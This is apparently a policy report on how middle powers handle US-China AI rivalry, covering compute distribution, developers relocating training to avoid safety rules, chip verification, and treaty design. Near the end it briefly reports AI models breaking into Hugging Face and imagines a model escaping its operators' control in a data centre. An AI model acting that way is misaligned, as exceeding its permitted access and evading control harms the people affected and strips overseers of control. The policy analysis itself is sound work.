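Among the focus countries, the most visible decisions after the cut-off were Brazil's and Indonesia's signatures in Shanghai on 16 July. Ministers had probably decided to sign before June, so the signatures were probably not a reaction to the cut-off. The Chinese proposal was already a year old, and no government had announced its membership before the ceremony. The suspension also lasted less than three weeks, too short for any government to change suppliers or pass a law. India and the Emirates remained in the American group.

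Its effect on long-term plans may be larger. A government that fears another cut-off can build its own models, but those will probably run on American chips. Japan's Noetra project, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and India's subsidised computing also relies on Nvidia and Google hardware. Downloading Chinese open-weight models costs less and protects against a cut-off, because no government can take back published weights. Brookings describes the best of these models as close to the frontier and available at very low cost.

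Switching to downloaded models would reduce a country's dependence but weaken safety controls. If Indonesia's government moved hospitals, banks and ministries to such models, no developer could filter the answers or cut off a criminal's access, and Indonesian institutions would have to prevent misuse themselves. The strategy also may not last, because Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to Reuters.

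### Are there technological swing states?

Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* offers a more hopeful account of how middle powers could use this rivalry. It argues that "technological swing states", Tran's term for countries that could act as brokers between Washington and Beijing, can delay their commitments, align selectively and translate between the two sets of rules.

Tran's cases fit the theory less well now than when Tran chose them. South Korea, Singapore and India had all signed Pax Silica by June 2026, and none is known to have joined WAICO. India did not delay much either. It signed in February, after the American ambassador announced in January that it would be invited.

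Selective alignment is much easier to find. India accepts American technology while reserving its decisions on Chinese suppliers, and Brazil went to the G7 and to Shanghai within five weeks. These cases suggest that a government can align selectively without great technical ability if it has something both sides want, such as a large market.

Kazakhstan is the clearest example. It is the only country known to belong to both groups, but it is not one of Tran's technological powers. It owes its bargaining position to its reserves of the critical minerals that advanced technology requires. China has already used its near-monopolies over such minerals to retaliate against American tariffs, so Washington has a strong reason not to expel another supplier. Kazakhstan can therefore resist pressure to choose, but it would need trained evaluators and access to both sides' models to check what the models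 can do and vouch for either side's.

Translating between the two systems would help safety most, but none of the focus countries does it. None certifies American models for Chinese officials or the reverse. One obstacle, which the draft letter shows, is that a broker has to belong to both systems. Another is that both Washington and Beijing must want the service. A certificate is useful only if they have made promises that someone can check, and they have made very few on frontier safety.

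### Carnegie's four scenarios

Whether hedging is worthwhile depends on how AI develops. In a Carnegie Endowment article, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy describe four possible futures, based on how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

| | Small gap to cheap alternatives | Large gap to cheap alternatives |
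|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a few develop systems that others can't easily copy. The gains come from huge amounts of computing power, and developers find ways to block distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and the gap with China widens. Washington then has a motive and the means to ration access, perhaps giving allied governments more than the public. For some middle powers, the best strategy in this world is to control something the frontier supply chain needs, so that cutting them off would hurt the United States too. The three researchers think such leverage is valuable in almost every future.

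The June cut-off fits this scenario, and they treat it as an early sign of it. The concentration of computing power fits too. According to Tanner and colleagues, a UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. But the strength of Chinese open-weight models suggests a smaller gap. If cheap models stay a few months behind the best, a government that loses access to Mythos loses an advantage only temporarily, and the American threat is much weaker.

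The focus countries' choices look sensible under different assumptions about the gap between American and Chinese AI. India and the Emirates, which gave priority to American technology, gain most if the gap is large. If it is small, Brazil and Indonesia gain more from a Chinese-led body that promotes open-source AI. Kazakhstan's supply-chain leverage would be useful in either case. The governments may not have reasoned this way, and Brazil's choice probably owed as much to its long support for a larger role for developing countries.

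The size of the gap also matters for safety, because middle powers may be freer to regulate when their rules would be less useful. With a large gap, a few American companies control the most dangerous capabilities, so one country could set effective rules, but governments that need access would be reluctant to demand tests or reports from its companies. With a small gap, they could regulate more freely because they would have other suppliers, but their rules would have less reach because many developers in several countries could produce dangerous models and publish the weights.

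### Do the great powers' terms drive divergence on safety?

The differences between middle powers' safety rules mostly predate this contest. India chose voluntary guidelines in November 2025, three months before it signed either American text. Brazil's deputies were delaying the country's AI bill long before the ceremony in Shanghai, and South Africa had already withdrawn its draft policy in April 2026. The terms Washington and Beijing offered cannot explain these earlier decisions, although American opposition to regulation was already well known and may have influenced all three.

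Membership is also a poor guide to how strictly a country regulates. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, and five weeks later the Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act. South Korea, an original signatory, has a binding AI law. On the Chinese side, the study by Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil has more binding rules on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction it covered outside Europe, while Indonesia had no AI statute at the end of 2025.

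The best evidence of governments' own priorities comes from the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance received before it met in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Not all of these governments were middle powers, and a government that most wants engineers and data centres may still want models tested. But the ranking suggests that many governments would treat safety as secondary even without pressure from Washington or Beijing.

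The great powers' terms matter more for what governments can do together. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance as a route to "real AI sovereignty". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that American officials are willing to discuss some real-world harms with allies. Such talks would leave out China. WAICO offers global governance without the United States. A middle power that wanted one set of rules for American and Chinese developers would have to look to the UN Dialogue, which brings together all 193 member states but so far has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

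The terms may also prevent rules that would otherwise appear. An Indian minister who proposed mandatory tests before release would have to answer American negotiators, who could cite India's pledge to adopt regulation that promotes innovation, and Indian companies worried about losing access to American models. If the minister then dropped the idea, the effect would be hard to observe because there would be no withdrawn bill to count.

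Australia may provide a clearer test. It was among the first to sign Pax Silica, and EconoTimes reported in November that the Australian government plans to impose six safety duties on frontier AI companies that want to operate there, with a regulator able to impose significant penalties. The government has set no date for the legislation. If Washington objects and Australia gives way, that would be much stronger evidence that American terms drive divergence than anything in the declarations. If the law passes and Australia stays in Pax Silica, India's government would have less reason to see its own signature as an obstacle to regulation.

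## Could AI developers move computing power to escape safety rules?

A government planning duties for frontier developers, as Australia is, has to consider whether they would train their models elsewhere. Current rules give them little reason to, because testing and reporting cost far less than a late or insecure data centre, and EU and California duties apply to models offered in those markets wherever they were trained. A binding cap on training would give developers a much stronger reason to leave. Whether they did would depend mostly on whether the United States kept supplying chips to the country they moved to.

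### Why computing power is easier to govern than data or ideas

Training a frontier model takes data, methods and computing power. People can copy data and methods across a border in minutes, but computing power comes from huge numbers of costly chips that need buildings, electricity and cooling.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives three reasons why AI's reliance on computing hardware helps governments. First, the supply chain is concentrated. Many of its steps are carried out by only one to three companies, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Second, the sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks large sites through satellite images and building permits. Third, regulators can count chips and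 operations. A site's electricity supply also limits how many chips it can run. According to figures Epoch AI published in April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, drew 824 megawatts and had the computing power of about a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

This reasoning assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous computing power in a few places. Belfield acknowledges that the argument would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread one training run over many distant sites.

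The state where a data centre is located decides whether the owner may build it and whether it gets electricity. It can also send inspectors and require the owner to disclose its customers, but it usually has much less power over the people who use the chips. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities linked to companies headquartered in a country from those that foreign companies carry out there, and warn that neither connection alone gives the government control. Many frontier developers rent their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs from cloud providers. A Malaysian ministry might therefore have authority over a building's owner but none over the Californian company training a model inside it. An inspector could count the chips, but would need the operator's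 records to learn what they were computing.

Host states can offer AI developers something valuable by approving data centers faster. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center over a twelve-year life in ten countries. A one-year delay would cost an American site $543 million, more than a doubling of its electricity price ($441 million) or the loss of typical state tax breaks ($338 million). A government that can shorten its approval times therefore has considerable room to set conditions. In the same model, three months are worth $178 million, so a company would still gain if a host offered a faster permit in exchange for safety disclosures that cost a small part of that.

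### Which countries have the chips

The answer depends on whether one counts chips by location, owner, electricity use or performance. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the most recent estimate by location, made in October 2026 from customs records. The table compares it with an estimate by owner and a forecast.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI computing power has gone since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
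| Who owned it at the end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | At most 24% |
| Forecast for 2031, by electricity capacity | Just under 70% | About 15% | About 16% |

The figure for American ownership covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, so the true share is higher. The forecast comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI. According to the forecast, estimates for China vary widely because Chinese chips do less work per watt, so China has about 11% of the world's AI capacity measured in gigawatts but only around 5% measured in H100-equivalents. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that figures for Chinese systems are lower bounds, since researchers can verify only some of the systems.

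None of these shares measures frontier training directly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power does not go to the top laboratories. A country could therefore have 5% of the chips and no frontier training, or host a large training run with a much smaller share.

Some published figures for computing power are wrong. *UAE Ranks Second Globally in AI Superpower Rankings* (2025), published by UAE Preferred on a promotional website, puts the country's computing power at the equivalent of 23.1 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had delivered only about 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The ranking also counts 188,000 chips in the country. For both figures to be right, each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s. The total probably includes hardware that nobody has bought yet.

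### What the Gulf and Asia are building

The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). G42, the AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, leads it. The first stage is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) gave that schedule for the first 200 megawatts, and *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in early December 2026 that the two buildings for them were complete. Those 200 megawatts are 4% of the campus's planned capacity and less than 1% of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026, which Europe 2031 estimates at roughly 30 gigawatts.

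Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Six people familiar with the campus told Reuters that officials were revising the plan, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). They expect a network of sites across the country, some underground, instead of one campus. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Electricity could also become a constraint, because the full campus might use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

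Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and company to the most advanced models, which would be everyday use rather than training. But OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents it as part of a vision of "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world". Even the first 200 megawatts could support large training runs. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, they would hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents. If each performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that, the site could complete 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about twelve days. The cluster's partners have not announced plans for such a run.

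Saudi Arabia's totals are even further from completion. Humain, the state-backed AI company, plans more than 6 gigawatts and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. At Stargate UAE's price, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion and $2.5 billion would pay for about 80 megawatts, though Humain could build more by borrowing. Europe 2031 counts only 3.5 gigawatts of announced Saudi projects.

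India has announced about 5 gigawatts in three large projects, by the same count. Its government's aims are clearer in a smaller project. In February 2026, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to install an 8-exaflop supercomputer (8 × 10^18 operations a second) in India. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) notes that Emirati money will pay for it but that Indian governance and data localisation rules will apply. The machine is meant for research and local innovation. At 40% efficiency it would need about a year to complete 10^26 operations, so it is poorly suited to frontier training.

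Indonesia is not on Europe 2031's list of countries with gigawatt-scale announcements, but Malaysia, which is outside the focus group, has a data centre that ranked fifth in the world by power on Epoch AI's list in April 2026. At 473 megawatts, DayOne's Nusajaya site had more than twice the capacity that the Emirati campus had completed eight months later. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

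If builders completed every gigawatt-scale project that Europe 2031 lists in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil, the four countries would have 16 gigawatts, about 4% of the 370 gigawatts it forecasts worldwide for 2031. A single frontier run needs less than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest AI supercomputer could need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if past trends continue, so the Emirati campus might not be able to host the very largest runs by then. It could still host runs well above today's legal thresholds.

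### How Washington decides who gets chips

Most of these projects depend on American permission. President Biden's diffusion rule, which put India in its second tier, would have limited chip imports by companies in most countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the rule would hurt Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, whose AI plans depended on getting more chips. It also warned that the rule would push countries towards open-source models, with China as the main contributor. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, the same week it unveiled the Emirati campus, and has since negotiated mostly with one government at a time.

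The Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips, according to Reuters. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. These terms protect American technology from China, but they don't require anyone who rents the chips to test a model for dangerous capabilities or publish a safety framework. Washington could add such conditions to the licences, since it already requires the buyers to report.

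President Trump also agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its older H200 chips to approved customers in China. But *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports.

Smuggling has weakened export controls but has not made them ineffective. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading supercomputers of early 2026. Both estimates suggest that smuggling matters greatly to Chinese developers but has not closed their gap with American ones.

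Malaysia shows the consequences for a host country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 for shipping American AI chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported a seizure in October, worth about 0.4% of the suspected total. In November Malaysia told its data centres to comply with new American chip rules. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had put about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres on hold as the controls approached. Investors evidently consider a host country's standing in Washington when deciding where to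 invest.

### Laws that let foreign rules apply on local soil

Some governments try to attract data centres by promising that their own law will not apply to a foreign customer's data. The idea started with governments' own records. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, in a facility with protections similar to an embassy's, which is why people call such sites data embassies. Bahrain extended the idea to commercial customers in Legislative Decree 56 of 2018, which applies a foreign customer's home law to data the customer stores with a cloud provider in Bahrain.

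Saudi Arabia's communications regulator went further in a draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, which describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use, with privileges agreed between the two states. In an extended hub, a company would operate a data centre under the law of a partner state. In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would host foreign customers' data under the law of a state that the Saudi authorities have approved, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders.

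An American company that trained a model in a Saudi data embassy under American law would have the same duties as at home. It could avoid those duties if the site were governed by the law of an approved state with weaker rules, or if the American government could not enforce its rules abroad. Inspection is the more immediate problem. A host that gives up jurisdiction over a building may lose the right to enter it or ask who uses it, while the customer's government may have no inspectors nearby. Both governments could then have partial authority over the site without either knowing what happened there.

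It is also unclear how far these laws would cover training. They mainly deal with data owned by customers. Model weights might count as such data, but a host country could plausibly argue that it could still regulate the use of its electricity and chips. A government drafting a data-embassy law could settle the question by keeping the power to inspect hardware and record large users, even if it left the contents of files to foreign law.

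In India's supercomputer deal, by contrast, a foreign company supplies the machine but Indian rules apply. India can demand this partly because the project serves its own researchers. A Gulf state that wants foreign customers has more reason to let them operate under their home countries' laws.

### Has a developer moved training to avoid a safety rule?

None of the projects above is such a case. Their backers cite energy, capital, access to chips and relations between governments. The timing of Stargate UAE also suggests that safety rules were not a motive, since OpenAI and its partners announced it in May 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied and before California had passed SB 53.

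A developer could have moved computing power to escape safety rules without the public knowing, because developers rarely publish where they trained a model and would be unlikely to announce such a move. The rules are also too recent and too mild to have tested whether developers would leave. So far, developers have responded to unwelcome rules in cheaper ways, such as Meta's exclusion of Europeans from its Llama 4 licence.

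The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence of how developers might respond to a severe restriction. Export controls deny these companies the best chips, which is a far heavier burden than a reporting duty. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can build a data centre anywhere and use it remotely, so chips in Malaysia can still serve companies that Washington wants to exclude. Although these companies are trying to get around a limit on hardware rather than a safety rule, developers could respond similarly to any rule that denied them enough computing power.

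### When moving would pay

A developer gains from moving if

S > M + L

where S is the compliance cost it saves, M is the cost of moving, and L is the expected loss of chips, markets and security. The figures for data centres come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They modelled 100 megawatts, which they consider too small for frontier training now, so the example multiplies their results by ten for a site of 1 gigawatt. The site is then worth about $100 billion over its life. If moving delays it by three months, M is about $1.8 billion.

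The remaining figures are assumptions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Washington stops supplying chips to the new host and the site loses all its value. L is then $5 billion. The example leaves out the loss of markets and security, which makes moving look better than it probably is. It also assumes that moving frees the developer from the rule, which is not true of today's EU and Californian duties.

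The example compares three rules. The first requires testing and reporting, which costs $50 million a year, or $0.6 billion over twelve years. The second requires approval before each large training run and leaves a fifth of the site idle for one month a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of new chips initially bring in nearly $200 million a month, so the idle time would cost at most $4.8 billion over twelve years. The third is a binding cap that prevents the developer from training its most valuable models, at an assumed cost of $20 billion.

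| Rule | Saved by moving | Cost of moving | Expected loss | Best choice | Risk of losing chips above which moving never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting | $0.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | Stay | Any |
| Approval before each run | $4.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | Stay | 3% |
| Binding cap | $20 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | Move | 18% |

Testing and reporting rules would not justify moving computing power abroad, even if the supply of chips there were certain. Whether approval requirements would justify it is much less clear, because a slower regulator or a safer host country could change the answer. A mandatory six-month wait would probably affect the decision more as the cap does than as testing and reporting rules do.

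The cost of moving matters less than it seems to. In the model, a new data centre takes about 22 months to start operating in the Emirates and 24 in the United States, so a developer planning a new site might save time by choosing Abu Dhabi. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that these estimates are uncertain, and war may already have lengthened the Emirati one. A developer that rents chips in an existing building avoids most of the cost. With M at zero, the cap's figure in the last column would rise only from 18% to 20%.

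The expected loss from attacks and theft matters far more. Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in April, and in September Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered from the March attacks. Model weights stored at a second site are also at risk of theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so none could reliably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee.

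### How a binding cap changes the calculation

A cap would give developers a strong reason to move, but whether they do depends on who enforces it. Suppose the United States adopts a cap and refuses chips to any host that ignores it. If a developer then sees a 50% chance of losing its chip supply, its expected loss, L, rises to $50 billion and moving no longer pays. If the United States adopts the cap at home but keeps exporting chips to the Gulf, the risk of losing supply may stay near 5%, and the developer moves. If the United States adopts no cap, American developers have no cap to escape.

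A country that wanted to host banned training would struggle to replace American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site.

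This threat works less well against chips that a host already has, because cutting off future supplies would not switch them off. A developer that needs only one forbidden run has to recover only the cost of renting the chips and copying its data, rather than keep a site profitable for twelve years. By the earlier estimate, 200 megawatts could complete 10^26 operations in less than two weeks, whereas a government might need months to notice, investigate and agree on a penalty. A cap would therefore need a way to detect large runs in progress in every country with a site of that size.

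The build-outs described above make this problem worse. In 2024, a developer that wanted to leave the United States would have had to build a frontier-scale site first. By the end of the decade, it might be able to rent one in Abu Dhabi, even if the Emirates had no intention of weakening a cap.

### Open-weight models need no relocation

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can avoid safety rules at almost no cost and without risking a data centre or chip supply. If India required developers to filter answers about weapons, a user in Mumbai could download a model and run it without the filter, whatever the law of the country where the developer trained it.

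Compute governance can still cover the original training run, which needs a large site, but it is much less effective for later adaptations. If someone adapted a published model trained with 10^26 operations, using 1% of that computing power, the adaptation would take 10^24 operations, well below the thresholds for systemic risk in Europe and for frontier models in California. India's planned supercomputer could do this in under four days, as could many machines that no regulator tracks.

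A middle power therefore cannot protect itself from dangerous open weights by regulating data centres on its own territory. The country with authority over the developer would have to regulate it before it published the weights. A rule that bound only American developers would leave a large gap, because Chinese open-weight models are also strong. A laboratory in the Gulf with enough chips could also publish a frontier model, and other governments' restrictions on their own developers would not prevent it.

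Middle powers that want open weights in case the United States cuts them off again have reason to oppose a general ban, as do researchers who want to study the models. Both groups would lose less under a rule limited to models that have failed tests for dangerous capabilities, provided they could trust the tests.

### Checking where the chips are and who uses them

One proposal for enforcing chip controls is location verification, which helps regulators find out where a chip is. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined what such methods can and cannot do, as Tavenner explains. Washington could use location checks to learn that chips sold to a company in Malaysia had left the country, which would help it act against smuggling. But it could not use them to find out who was using chips that had stayed in place,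 or for what. Location checks would therefore not detect a developer that broke a cap by renting an authorised data centre in Abu Dhabi.

Belfield proposes a more complete system, in which each advanced chip would have a unique number in a registry, the seller and later owners would record every transfer, and auditors would inspect sites at random. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to random chips, an idea Belfield credits to the researcher Yonadav Shavit. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation, so companies would not have to reveal trade secrets. The auditor would still need usage reports to compare with the answers, because an everyday service and a banned training run might look alike.

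Either the company's home country or the country hosting the data centre could collect those reports. Belfield described American policy in 2024 as requiring companies to report large data centres, frontier training runs and big foreign jobs on data centres they own. Much of that policy depended on President Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since repealed. A host country could require every site above a certain power capacity to register its owner, its chips and any customer that rents more than a set amount of computing power, and could make the site's electricity connection conditional on registration.

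Host-country reporting would suit middle powers because a ministry would not need staff able to test frontier models, and the duty would fall on companies with buildings in the country, which cannot leave as easily as software providers can. The government would also gain information that it could trade for access to models or chips. The main drawback is that customers might prefer a neighbouring country with no reporting requirement. That competition would hurt small, unfinished sites most, while a country with chips already installed could probably set conditions at little risk.

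Malaysia's experience suggests that many governments do not yet have this information. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of who bought chips in the country. Malaysia has one of the world's five largest AI data centres, yet it had to ask Washington for the buyers' names. It would have had even more difficulty finding out which of them was training a frontier model.

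## Could a safety agreement work if large middle powers stayed out?

An agreement on frontier AI could work today without India, Brazil or the Gulf states if the United States and China both joined it. No frontier developer is based in those countries, and together they probably have only a few percent of the world's AI computing power. The Gulf states' absence would do damage first, because they are building sites that could host a training run the agreement banned. For now the bigger problem is that the United States and China have promised only to discuss AI risks and warn each other of incidents, and neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

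### The proposals and whose consent they need

The smallest proposal is a deal between the United States and China, the only countries with frontier developers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by a Geneva security institute, argues that the major powers already worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems their operators cannot control. It describes a compact, drawn up by the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, that would cover only these dangers, in models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations. The article also favours testing before release and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. It is too optimistic in places, counting Brazil among the countries that have passed AI laws, though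 Brazil's bill is still in the Chamber of Deputies, and citing an American testing scheme that is voluntary.

Belfield proposes a more elaborate system, in which national regulators would first require companies to give notice of frontier training runs, then to submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually to wait for approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise these national rules, monitor whether states enforced them, promote research and share the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests and ending with trial inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny the most advanced chips to any state whose rules the agency had not certified. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. *Advancing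 a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, written mostly by Chinese institutions, would instead give the United Nations the central role.

Other proposals start from a prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A month earlier, at the opening of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so, and less than four weeks remain.

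The last proposal, from the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, would have middle powers start a coalition without the United States or China and then press the two countries to join. The table shows which countries could stay out of each proposed agreement without making it fail.

| Proposal | Cannot work without | Could tolerate the absence of |
|---|---|---|
| US-China deal | The United States and China | Middle powers, until one has enough chips for a banned run |
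| AI agency and chip agreement | The states that supply chips and the machines to make them | Most importers, which would lose their chips |
| Ban or pause on superintelligence | The United States, China and any state with a large enough site | States with few chips |
| Red lines | States with developers for banned capabilities, nearly every state for banned uses | Depends on the line |
| Middle-power coalition | States whose exports or markets the great powers would miss | The United States and China at first, but not for long |

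### Where the US-China talks stand

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to reopen a dialogue on AI safety that had been paused since 2024, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Officials held the first session in September during trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Their statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,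 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The presidents are due to meet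 again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two powers have started work on the incident warnings, and perhaps the testing methods, in the compact that the Strategic Foresight Group wants. They have not agreed a threshold or a limit, or given each other any means of checking. The channel also leaves out everyone else, so if a model escaped its operators' control in an Abu Dhabi data centre, Beijing would learn of it only if the Emirates or Washington chose to report it.

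Calls from industry have not closed this gap. The heads of several leading laboratories asked for slower development after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and politicians also called for stricter rules. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A company that slows down alone may fall behind, and rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. The companies therefore depend on governments to act, but by early December their calls had not led to a law or an international limit.

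In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rules protect the American lead, but they also show that a chip-supplying country can impose rules on a data centre in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates whether or not the host government has joined a treaty.

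### How treaties deal with holdouts

Treaty negotiators have a few standard tools for dealing with countries that will not join. One is the rule that decides when a treaty takes effect. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, opened for signature in September 1987. To take effect, it needed ratification by eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The United States, Western Europe and Japan used most of the chemicals, so no developing country could delay the treaty, and it took effect in January 1989.

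The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the danger of letting individual states block an agreement. In August 1996, India blocked the text in the negotiating conference, which required consensus. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, including India, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

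An AI agreement could set a threshold for taking effect, as the Montreal Protocol did, but base it on computing power. If states hosting 80% of the world's AI chips had to ratify it, the United States (72%) could not bring it into effect alone, but the United States and China (82%) could. Only the United States could block it alone, since all other countries together host 28% of the chips, so no single middle power could stop it. The agreement could take effect without China if the United States and states hosting nearly half of the chips outside those two countries ratified it.

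Trade limits make staying out expensive. From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could not import the main controlled chemicals from countries outside it, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to those countries. A country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat did much to make membership nearly universal. The threat was credible because the parties made most of the chemicals and lost little by refusing to trade.

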